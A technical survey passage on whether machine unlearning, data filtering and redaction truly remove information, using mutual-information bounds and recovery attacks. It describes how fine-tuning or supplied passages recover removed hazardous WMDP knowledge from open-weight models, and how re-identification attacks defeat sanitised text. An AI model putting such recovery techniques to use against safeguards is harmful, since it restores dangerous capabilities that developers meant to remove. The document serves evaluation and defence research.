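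Xu and colleagues prove that pooling can hide at most the variation of the distributions across positions, divided by four times the smallest probability of any token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the smallest probability is at most 1/50,257, and the formula multiplies the variation by more than 12,000. They acknowledge that without further assumptions the pooled value gives no guarantee for whole texts. The pooled value does limit how much the average probability of one chosen word can differ between forget and retained texts, which might help with a name but not with a memorised passage.

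### Results on two books

Xu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a Harry Potter novel and Llama on *Careless People*, a 2025 memoir published after that model's release. They compared each unlearned model with the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the retained part of the book. For the memoir, this is a fair substitute for retraining. The Harry Potter novel was probably in the pretraining data, so the comparison model may also contain information from it.

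In one experiment, GPT-2 had to forget the sentences about three characters, one after another. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly after all three steps, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. The other methods are gradient difference; KL-GA, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for moving away from the original model; and DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers.

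| Method | Retained text | Unseen text | Hermione | Snape | Ron | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting-MarI | 60.4% | 34.9% | 13.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 38.5 |
| Gradient difference | 78.2% | 31.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% | 16.0% | 61,550 |
| KL-GA | 49.3% | 28.9% | 9.6% | 14.7% | 7.1% | 34 billion |
| DPO | 79.9% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 46.0% | 50.4% | 40.3 |

Forgetting-MarI best balances forgetting against keeping the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Gradient difference and KL-GA caused about as much forgetting but destroyed that ability, and DPO caused much less forgetting. However, Forgetting-MarI left the model much worse at predicting the forgotten sentences than at predicting a book from the same series that was not in the fine-tuning data. A model that had never trained on those sentences would probably score closer to 35% than 15%. An attacker could treat unusually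 poor predictions as a sign that a text was in the forget set.

After unlearning, Llama still predicted 34.3%, 30.2% and 27.8% of the tokens in the three portions of *Careless People* it was meant to forget. The comparison model's scores on the same portions would show how much of this came from memory.

Xu and colleagues also ran a published detector based on a text's least likely tokens. It gave almost the same result for the unlearned GPT-2 as for the comparison model. This is good evidence that the unlearning works against that detector, but the evidence comes from an attack, not from the theorem. The paper gives no numerical value of the theorem's limit for any tested model.

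### The theory of marginal unlearning

Xu and Strohmer give the general theory behind this penalty. As in their test of a model's outputs, a fair coin chooses between retained data and the mixture. Their strictest definition, ε-marginal unlearning, requires that no set of outputs change the odds between the two sources by more than a factor of e^ε.

This resembles the formal definition of approximate unlearning, but the mixture makes it much weaker. Suppose forget records make up 1% of the mixture and ε is 0.1, which allows a factor of 1.105. An output can then be up to (1.105 − 0.99)/0.01, or 11.5, times as likely for a forget record as for a retained one. If forget records make up 10% of the mixture, the limit is about 2 times.

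Mutual information controls a version of the definition that allows exceptions. If the true mutual information is at most μ nats, the odds stay within the factor e^ε except for a share of outputs no larger than

√(2μ) / tanh(ε/2).

For ε = 0.1 with exceptions for at most 5% of outputs, μ must be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats. If μ is 0.001 nats, up to 89% of outputs could be exceptions.

This theorem is correct for the true mutual information, but the algorithm's last step only estimates that value, and it returns what Xu and Strohmer call a "certificate estimate". In their test on handwritten digits, a classifier had to forget nearly all the threes, and they used only the average probability of each digit. They state that this is a proxy, not the full mutual information. Like the pooled value, it is generally too low because averaging discards differences between individual images. They stopped training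 once the proxy had fallen by 15%, so the experiment shows that accuracy moved towards the retrained model's, but it does not show a near-zero bound.

Xu and Strohmer also connect their definition to retraining. They bound the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' overall output distributions by the sum of three terms:

- **Prediction error.** This term is √½ × (√a + √b), where a and b measure how far each model's predictions on retained data are from the true probabilities, in nats.
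- **Mutual information.** With a fair coin, this term is √(2I).
- **The retrained model's own response.** This is the difference between its outputs on retained data and on the mixture.

If a and b are both 0.01, the first term is 0.14 even with zero mutual information. Checking two of the errors, b and the final term, requires knowledge of the retrained model, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. Two models can also have the same overall output distribution but give different answers to individual inputs.

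### Which inequalities are upper bounds

Two other methods treat forgetting as compression. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRFU*, apply it to image classifiers that already add noise to their representations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, leave the classifier's weights alone and insert a small trained transformation before its last layer. Both minimise formulas meant to limit mutual information, but the formulas differ in what they guarantee:

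| Formula | Direction | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CRFU, inputs | True upper bound | The released model keeps its noise |
| CRFU, labels | Lower bound, apart from a constant | Depends on a learned predictor |
| Representation Unlearning, forget images | True upper bound | The developer adds the assumed noise to the released model |
| Pooled Forgetting-MarI | Lower bound on the value by position | None |

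CRFU's formula for inputs works because the model states its own noise. For each image, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the representation Z, then draws the number from that Gaussian distribution. For any fixed distribution q,

average KL(Z given the image, from q) = I(image; Z) + KL(Z overall, from q).

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound, however poorly q matches the data. Wang and colleagues use a standard Gaussian for q, which gives an exact formula. If a representation has 64 numbers, each with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 0.32 nats.

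The formula for labels replaces the unknown probability of a label given Z with a trained predictor's probability. Training can lower the formula's value by making the predictor wrong, even when the label can still be read from Z. Head distillation passed output tests in the same way. If Z depends on the label only through the image, the bound on information about the input already limits information about the label.

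Even a valid upper bound can apply to the wrong quantity. CRFU limits how well Z distinguishes one erased image from another when those images are the model's inputs. Suppose the model gives all erased images the same distribution of Z and gives other images different ones. If that shared distribution is q, the bound is zero, but Z still reveals that an image belongs to the forget set.

Wang and colleagues want to stop attackers who compare a model's outputs before and after unlearning to reconstruct erased images. They report that CRFU raised the reconstruction error by about 200% on handwritten digits, with a 1.5% loss of accuracy. This is useful evidence that CRFU defends against the attack, but the bound doesn't prove that it does. The attacker in their study queries both models with other images, so information about the erased images comes through the weights. The attacker also has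 the original model's outputs, and no bound on the unlearned model can limit what those reveal.

Representation Unlearning has a further gap between the proof and the released system. The classifier is deterministic, so Almudévar and Ortega assume Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to derive a finite bound. The training formula then reduces to half the average squared distance between the transformed forget images and the representations of all images, so training doesn't require adding noise. If the released model also adds no noise, an attacker sees more information than the bound covers.

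The bound also can't approach zero in practice. The squared distance is smallest when every forget image is mapped to the average of all representations. The representations of the forget images then contain no information about which forget image was the input, but the bound still equals half the total variance of all representations. With 512 dimensions and a variance of 0.1 in each, that is 25.6 nats. Forget images mapped to a single point may also be easy to distinguish from other images.

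Developers who lack the retained data can use a variant that replaces it with the last layer's weights for each class. The forget formula is still an upper bound under the same noise assumption, because the bound holds for any distribution q. The formula for preserving retained data becomes an approximation, because it treats the class weights as if they were real representations.

The method worked well for whole classes. After it forgot five classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on them was 0.2%, and accuracy on the other classes was 73.4%, against 74.4% for a retrained model. When the forget set was a random 10% of the training data, a membership inference attack gave a less favourable picture:

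| Dataset | Original model | Unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.2% | 75.6% | 73.0% |

On the first two datasets, the attack was about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, so minimising the formula had barely affected what the attack detected. Almudévar and Ortega nevertheless describe the method's results as close to retraining.

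### A proof for linear probes

*LEACE* (2023) gives a narrower but much firmer guarantee. It changes a representation as little as possible while giving every class the same average. A linear probe's average score for a class depends only on that class's average representation, so after the change all classes have the same average score. For any convex loss, including those usually used to train probes, replacing each score with this shared average can't increase the loss. A probe that ignores its input can therefore reach a loss at least as low as any linear probe's, so the usable information for linear probes is zero.

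The result is exact for the data used to calculate the change. On new data, the averages will differ slightly, so an evaluator has to allow for sampling error.

Two classes can have equal averages and still differ in ways that a nonlinear probe can use. Suppose a number in the representation averages zero for both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 for one class and 3 for the other. A linear probe extracts no usable information from it as measured by loss, which is what the guarantee covers, but a single well-placed cutoff would still be right about 62% of the time. A probe that checks whether the number is far from zero can be right 74% of the time, or 99% with ten independent numbers of this kind.

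### A bound on outputs does not cover the weights

Xu and Strohmer correctly point out that, by the data-processing inequality, their guarantee also covers anything computed from a model's outputs alone. This is useful to a company that offers a model only through an online service, if the bound also covers repeated queries and the prompts users actually send.

A bound on the information in a model's outputs does not limit the information in the layers and weights that produce them. An attacker with the weights can read hidden layers or train the model further, and the bound covers neither attack because neither works only from the outputs. Almudévar and Ortega say their method leaves the original representation intact, so such attackers could recover it. They suggest fine-tuning the whole encoder with the same formulas, which they say would erase the information from the weights. This would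 remove the original representation, but a bound on the new one would still not limit what further training could recover.

*Forgetting-MarI* is less clear on this point. Xu and colleagues call their detectors "white-box", a term that usually means full access to a model's weights, but these detectors use only token probabilities. Resistance to them is therefore weak evidence that someone who downloads the model could not recover the information. Of the methods here, only adding noise to the weights aims for a bound that would apply to that person, and that bound is the hardest to make small.

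### Training against the measurement

A developer who trains a model to lower an estimate of mutual information shouldn't use the same estimate as proof that the training worked. Training can lower the estimate by removing information, but also by moving it to where the estimator doesn't detect it. For the pooled penalty, differences between texts or positions can cancel out. For a learned predictor, the model can change its representations in ways the predictor handles badly.

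Choosing the finished model with the lowest estimate causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with 0.05 bits of remaining information, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.013 bits on average, so a developer who reports it would understate the remaining information by a factor of about four.

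Xu and colleagues found that their penalty correlated almost perfectly with GPT-2's accuracy on the forget set during training, which makes it a convenient control for the developer. But both numbers come from the same next-token predictions, so their agreement is weak evidence about information that those predictions don't use. The separate detector is a better check, and the membership attack on Representation Unlearning shows why such checks matter.

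Training can't push a true upper bound below the quantity it bounds. A developer can therefore safely minimise CRFU's formula for inputs and then report its value, as long as the calculation includes every erased image and the released model keeps its noise. If the images are a sample from a larger population, the developer needs a fresh sample for the final calculation and a margin for sampling error.

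## Hazardous knowledge held in a model's weights

Someone who downloads a model can train it further, which can restore knowledge that no prompt or probe revealed. The mutual information between a fact and the weights is the relevant quantity against this attacker.

If Y is the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning process, Deeb and Roger's condition for removal is

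I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

A different answer would then have made no predictable difference to the unlearned weights.

Nobody can estimate this quantity directly for a large model trained once. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is a property of the whole experiment of drawing data and training on them, not of one set of weights. Even 200 training runs, half with each of two possible answers, would give only 200 points in a space with billions of dimensions. A classifier's failure to tell the two groups apart would prove little, because no useful upper bound holds for such data without further assumptions.

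### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger test many facts in one model instead of repeating training many times to test one fact. The evaluator collects facts that the model knows and that are nearly independent of one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. After unlearning all of them, the evaluator splits them at random into two sets, T and V. An attacker retrains the model on T, and the evaluator tests it on V. The facts in T don't help anyone guess those in V, so accuracy clearly above chance on V means that the unlearned weights still held some of the answers, at least in a form that retraining on T helps to recover.

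Older relearning tests retrain a model on the removed material and measure how quickly its accuracy returns, so they can't distinguish recovering a fact from learning it again. Keeping V out of the retraining data avoids this problem.

The researchers used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Pretraining |
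| WMDP-Deduped | 785 cybersecurity and biology questions, filtered from 3,260 | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names and birth years | Fine-tuning |

In each case, they retrained on four groups of 157 questions (628 in total) and tested on a fifth group. Most experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on knowledge they were meant to keep.

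Every method failed on knowledge from pretraining. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on them from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. To check that the test did not detect knowledge that was absent, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%.

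Ordinary unlearning of the birthdays gave a different result. Retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but much more after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version of the dataset, where a small error gave some names two birthdays.

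*PrivUn* (2026) reports a similar test on personal details from Enron emails and news, with a retrained model for comparison. After unlearning by gradient ascent, direct questions recovered 0.4% of the records that the attacker didn't already have. Fine-tuning on records the attacker did have raised this to 54.7%, close to the original model's 60.6%. The same fine-tuning recovered 13.1% from the retrained model, so some details were guessable, but most of the recovered ones were not.

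### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into bits. With four equally likely answers, a wrong guess still leaves three candidates, so the uncertainty after the guess is at most

h(error) + error × log₂ 3.

At 60% accuracy this is 0.971 + 0.634 = 1.605 bits. The answer started with 2 bits of uncertainty, so the attacker must have gained at least 0.395 bits per question.

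A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because the rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, the unlearned one would score 52.8%, which implies at least 0.25 bits of mutual information. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which would give it a recovery rate of 42%.

The conversion also assumes that nobody could do better than chance without the model. *Deep Ignorance* found that picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. That rule alone gives at least 0.15 bits per question and requires no knowledge of biology. The paper therefore discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

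Suppose a retrained model gets 39 of 157 questions right, almost exactly the chance level. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy on questions of this kind is at most about 31%. A model that knew 8% of the facts and guessed the rest would score about that high. Even if no attack could do better than 31%, the weights could still hold about 0.3 bits per question, if they let an attacker rule out one wrong answer on nearly three-quarters of the questions.

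The table repeats the calculation for larger tests, each with a score of 25%:

| Questions | Highest plausible accuracy | Facts that could be fully intact | Bits per question, if no attack does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 31% | 8% | 0.30 |
| 314 | 29% | 6% | 0.21 |
| 868 | 27.5% | 3% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 25.7% | 1% | 0.04 |

The condition in the last column is strong. Without it, every row is consistent with the full 2 bits, because the weights could hold all the answers in a form this attack failed to reach. Adding questions measures this attack more precisely but gives no information about other attacks.

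### RMU under two kinds of test

Goel and colleagues' probes found only 0.07 to 0.09 bits of residual knowledge after RMU, the least of any method they tested. Retraining suggests that much more remains. Besides the 88% recovery on pretrained facts, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that retraining raised the accuracy of an RMU version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr by 27.8 percentage points from near chance. If accuracy started at 25%, it ended at about 53%, which implies at least 0.26 bits per question.

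The results are compatible because they concern different models, data and kinds of knowledge. Goel and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect that a question about an invented author belonged to the forget set. The retraining tests measured whether a model could answer questions about facts it had mostly learned in pretraining.

Random Birthdays is the closest match, because it also consists of invented facts learned through fine-tuning. On that dataset, retraining recovered much more after RMU than after gradient difference. Yet the probes found less information after RMU than after gradient difference (0.08 versus 0.32 bits on Llama). This fits the idea that RMU scrambles what probes read but leaves the facts in the weights, where retraining can recover them.

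### Unlearning built to resist retraining

Several groups have since tried to make unlearning last. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested the best case for unlearning by training on outputs. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the outputs matched almost perfectly. When they retrained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle did, which showed that its weights had kept something useful that no longer appeared in its outputs.

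A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues built on this result with a method that needs less computation. It applies unlearning to a model, partly overwrites the resulting weights with noise, and then trains the damaged model to copy the unlearned one. At its strongest setting, the method made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. Those tests used small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the method lowered general performance on MMLU by 4.88%, and other methods balanced resistance and general performance about as well.

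Ordinary unlearning may fail partly because it changes the wrong weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting personal details of invented people in known, randomly chosen weights. It scored each method by how well its changes distinguished the weights holding the details to be forgotten from other weights, where 0.5 is chance. In the 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO scored 0.515 for email addresses, although the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten them. A simple method that was given the right weights in advance scored 0.915 and leaked the fewest addresses under an attack that trained the model further. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well, so changing the right weights does not fully explain resistance.

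Other methods change how a model responds to retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that models recover knowledge quickly because most unlearning methods separate forget inputs from retain inputs along a few dominant directions in the representations, and retraining easily reverses that separation. The paper's method also separates them along minor directions, where the changes mostly survive retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested another method, BECON, on WMDP's biology questions. After retraining on 60 samples, a model unlearned with NPO alone answered 63% correctly, while one unlearned with NPO and BECON answered 36% correctly. The minimum information implied by these scores falls from 0.46 to 0.04 bits per question.

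That is a large improvement, but the attack was small. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning on the same benchmark once attackers had thoroughly tuned the speed of retraining. BECON came later and needs an equally thorough test.

### Models that never saw the data

Filtering the training data avoids having to remove knowledge from the weights, and it has produced some of the most resistant models so far. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after a keyword filter had removed 8% to 9% of the documents. It then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the removed topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

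Filtering individual tokens from training data can be more precise than discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, token filtering meant that learning medicine took 7,000 times as much compute.

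Two other groups changed pretraining itself. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let text labelled as biology update only a dedicated part of the network, then set that part to zero. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model:

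| Treatment | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Dedicated weights set to zero | 92 million | Not tested |
| Suppression during pretraining | Not tested | 2.09 million |

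The columns aren't comparable because the models, texts and targets differ. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so their figure shows how little RMU added.

Models pretrained with suppression needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up as models pretrained with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels. The filtered model caught up after about one novel's worth, which is far too little to teach medicine, so much of its improvement probably came from adapting to the style and vocabulary of medical papers. The number of tokens therefore measures how quickly a model learns a kind of text, and only indirectly which facts it held.

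Rosati and colleagues dispute that filtering makes models resistant at all. They took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rescaled some weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged but alters how training moves the weights. They then trained the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
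|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an evaluator allows for such rescaling. Accuracy on the training questions reflects how fast a model learns answers it has been shown. On held-out questions, the faster filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although that gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

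The last row, however, gives a strong reason not to treat slow recovery as proof that a model lacks the knowledge. Rescaling removed no knowledge from the unfiltered model, yet after the attack the rescaled model scored lower on held-out questions than the filtered model.

Filters also miss documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier used for *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, and more than half of what it flags is harmless. The 2% it misses could be thousands of documents in a large collection. Filtering is good evidence that a model learned little about a subject, but it doesn't show that the model's weights have zero mutual information with every fact about that subject.

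### Why bits do not measure danger

Mutual information counts every bit equally, whatever it is about. A four-digit door code has 13.3 bits, and a memorised page of a novel can have more than a thousand. Deleting the page but keeping the code would remove about 99% of the information without reducing the risk. Similarly, a model might forget 92% of a set of hazardous facts but keep the 8% that an attacker most needs. An average over questions would not reveal this, so an evaluator who knows which facts matter most should test those separately.

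Removed facts may also follow from facts that remain. If a developer deletes the fact that Anna is Ben's mother but keeps the facts that Carl is Ben's father and Anna is Carl's wife, the deleted fact is easy to infer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) reserves the term "deep unlearning" for cases where no stated set of rules can derive the target from the retained facts. This requires working backwards from the target to decide which supporting facts to cut, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) explains, and each cut removes a true fact from the model. Current methods do this badly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that forgotten knowledge leaked through questions that took several steps of reasoning, and that these questions sometimes recovered it more easily than direct ones.

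Deeb and Roger's definition would catch the family example, because weights that hold the two supporting facts also help to predict the third. It would not catch an answer that follows from ordinary chemistry, because it excludes anything guessable from general knowledge. A developer could therefore reach zero bits on every question the definition covers and still release a model that can work out dangerous answers. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover abilities such as programming, which are hard to split into independent facts.

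The number of bits that remain also doesn't determine how much work an attack takes. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with one parameter that starts at zero. Training on one harmful example moves it up or down depending on a secret label, and each harmless example afterwards shrinks it towards zero. If the first step is 0.1 and each later one shrinks the value by 10%, the parameter is about ±0.0005 after 50 harmless examples. The model's output is almost the same in both cases, but the sign still reveals the label, so the full bit remains.

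They also construct the opposite case, a model whose final representation contains no information about the labels but that still learns the task in a single training step, because the useful features underneath are intact and the attacker's data supply the labels. When a representation contains no information about the missing facts, an attacker has to get them from somewhere else, but the model can still learn them quickly.

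Finding those facts may be the harder part. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. It expects good data to be the bottleneck, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker who has a relevant document may not need to train the model at all. The paper's filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

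### What a failed recovery leaves open

Recovery tests have an advantage over estimates from probes and critics because they do what an attacker with the weights would do. A successful recovery also proves that information remained, without any assumption about how the data is distributed.

Failure is much weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining on some facts might not restore others if each fact is hidden in a different place. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, deliberately created a version of this problem. They divided WMDP into groups A, B and C. They made a model forget A while keeping B and C, then forget A and B while keeping C, and finally forget all three. They aimed to block each group separately, so that undoing one block would not undo the rest.

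With RMU as the underlying method, retraining on C left accuracy on A at 26%, which looks like successful removal. When Qian and colleagues changed only the format of the retraining data, accuracy on A rose to 36%. Unless the new texts taught some of A's answers, the first test missed knowledge that the model still held. Retraining on A brought accuracy on C back to at least 50%, so an evaluator who tried only one direction could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole model.

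A small gain after retraining can also have causes unrelated to forgetting. In the *TRIAGE* tests, models that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing because they had little lost accuracy to recover. Three versions of Llama 3.1 that unlearning had badly damaged gained at most 1.2 percentage points, perhaps because they could no longer answer questions of any kind. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy before and after retraining, and accuracy on knowledge the model should have kept.

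A stronger attack is more informative when it fails, but its failure doesn't set an upper bound on what other attacks could achieve. *Deep Ignorance* used attacks with more steps and more distinct examples than any of the earlier studies in its comparison, and it still describes its results as only a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve.

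## Redacted text, sanitised data and privacy guarantees

Someone who redacts a document or sanitises a dataset has to ask whether the released version still reveals the secret. Nobody can retrain a document as they can a model, but its readers can combine it with anything else they know. The quantity to measure is therefore a conditional mutual information,

I(secret; released version | what the reader knows),

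which is the average drop in a reader's uncertainty about the secret when that reader already has some background knowledge and then sees the release.

### How context restores a deleted name

Suppose a company with 1,024 employees publishes a report about a complaint. It blacks out the complainant's name but says that they work in the Bergen office and joined in 2019. A reader who has only a list of names learns nothing about who complained, so the text provides 0 bits. A reader with the staff directory can look up who fits the description. If only one employee does, the text provides all 10 bits needed to pick one name out of 1,024. If four do, it provides 8 bits.

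Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, give a formal definition of privacy that limits the mutual information between a release and a secret, given the public information. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as public, because a leak or a new website can add to it after the release.

*Contrastive Privacy* (2026) took 49 Reddit comments about the Avengers films and had language models remove anything that identified the franchise. One sanitised comment still mentioned a "single giant crossover with six or seven heroes" and films earning around 200 million. Most people who follow films could identify the franchise from these details.

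### Evaluations that try to recover the secret

Recent evaluations of sanitised text usually measure how much an attack can recover. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested Wikipedia biographies, court rulings and clinical notes with the personal details masked. Their attack first searches a collection of background documents for relevant passages. A language model then uses those passages to fill in a masked detail, and the process repeats until none are left. The attack recovered up to 80% of the masked details, and its accuracy improved with more background knowledge.

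Fano's inequality can convert an attacker's success rate into a lower bound on information in bits. If each masked name is one of 1,024 equally likely names and an attacker recovers 80% of them, the document and the attacker's background knowledge together provide at least 7.3 of the 10 bits needed to identify a name. To find out how much the document adds, an evaluator would also need to know how well the attacker does with background knowledge alone.

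Other evaluations look at more than whether names were deleted. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) links original records to sanitised ones and checks what the linked text still reveals. It concludes that current methods often protect privacy less than they appear to, including on medical notes. *RedacBench* (2026) tests whether a reader can still infer sensitive information after redaction. There, more advanced models and strategies improved security but often made the text much less useful.

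*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured this trade-off in systems where several language models pass messages to one another:

| Treatment of messages | Secrets that still leaked | Permitted disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – |
| Presidio, a standard tool for detecting personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS, which adapts to the recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

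RECONS appears to keep far more useful information for almost the same leakage, but only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained anything the system was allowed to disclose, so the last column is weak evidence. The leakage figures are more reliable and show that even blanket redaction let more than a quarter of the secrets through.

Evaluators increasingly use language models to judge what a redacted text still reveals, but a judge that misses facts can make any redaction look successful. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) therefore also tests its three judges on the unedited text, and counts a judge as valid only if it finds at least 70% of the known facts there.

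Few evaluations of sanitised text use neural estimates of mutual information. *Real-Time Privacy Risk Measurement with Privacy Tokens for Gradient Leakage* (2025) notes that mutual information "has not been widely applied to privacy quantification" and uses MINE to estimate how much the updates sent during training reveal about the data. *Image selective encryption analysis using mutual information in CNN based embedding space* (Messadi, Cervia and Itier, 2025) uses MINE to look for leaks in partly encrypted images.

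*SpinML* (2025) scores an image sanitiser by the average mutual information between original and sanitised image segments. It states that mutual information does not measure leaks of meaning, so it adds a second score. The true mutual information between a secret and a release would include those leaks, so the limitation comes from what the paper chose to measure. The paper also leaves out the text descriptions released with the images on the grounds that they are deterministic, but a deterministic description can reveal a secret completely.

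The closest case for text is *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). It uses MINE to estimate how much each language model's output reveals about a sensitive variable, and trains the system to lower that estimate. It then measures leakage with the same estimate, so a low value is weak evidence of privacy.

### A new classifier finds what the old one missed

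An older experiment shows how badly such training can mislead. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to hide the race, gender or age of people who wrote tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, which one classifier used for an unrelated task, such as judging whether the tweet was positive. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the hidden attribute. Training improved the adversary while changing the encoder to make the adversary fail.

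When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%. The table shows new attackers' accuracy on all four combinations. The last column uses Fano's inequality, before any allowance for sampling error:

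| Task and hidden attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary | Least information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.010 |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.050 |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.021 |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.015 |

The adversary's accuracy was about 50% in every case, but adversarial training had removed much less information than this suggested, though it had removed some. On tweets not used in training, the attacker for race in the sentiment task was even more accurate, at 59.7%. The race labels came from a model that used the tweet author's location and wording, so the attackers may have been detecting dialect more than race.

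Elazar and Goldberg found that new attackers could also predict the attribute from the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not merely memorised how to hide it in those tweets. The new attackers probably succeeded because the encoder only has to defeat the current version of the adversary at each step of training. It can keep changing how it represents the attribute before the adversary learns to detect it, but a classifier trained on the finished encoder has time to learn the final representation.

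Stronger adversaries reduced the leak, but none removed it completely. The researchers tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units instead of 300, gave the adversary more weight in training, and used several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task fell to 54.8%. No setting worked best everywhere. The researchers advise developers to test with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

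*A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) tests text obfuscation against two kinds of attacker, which both try to identify the author, or the author's gender, from obfuscated text. A static attacker trains on ordinary text. An adaptive attacker first runs the obfuscation on its training text, so it can learn which clues survive. Its failure is therefore better evidence of privacy than a static attacker's.

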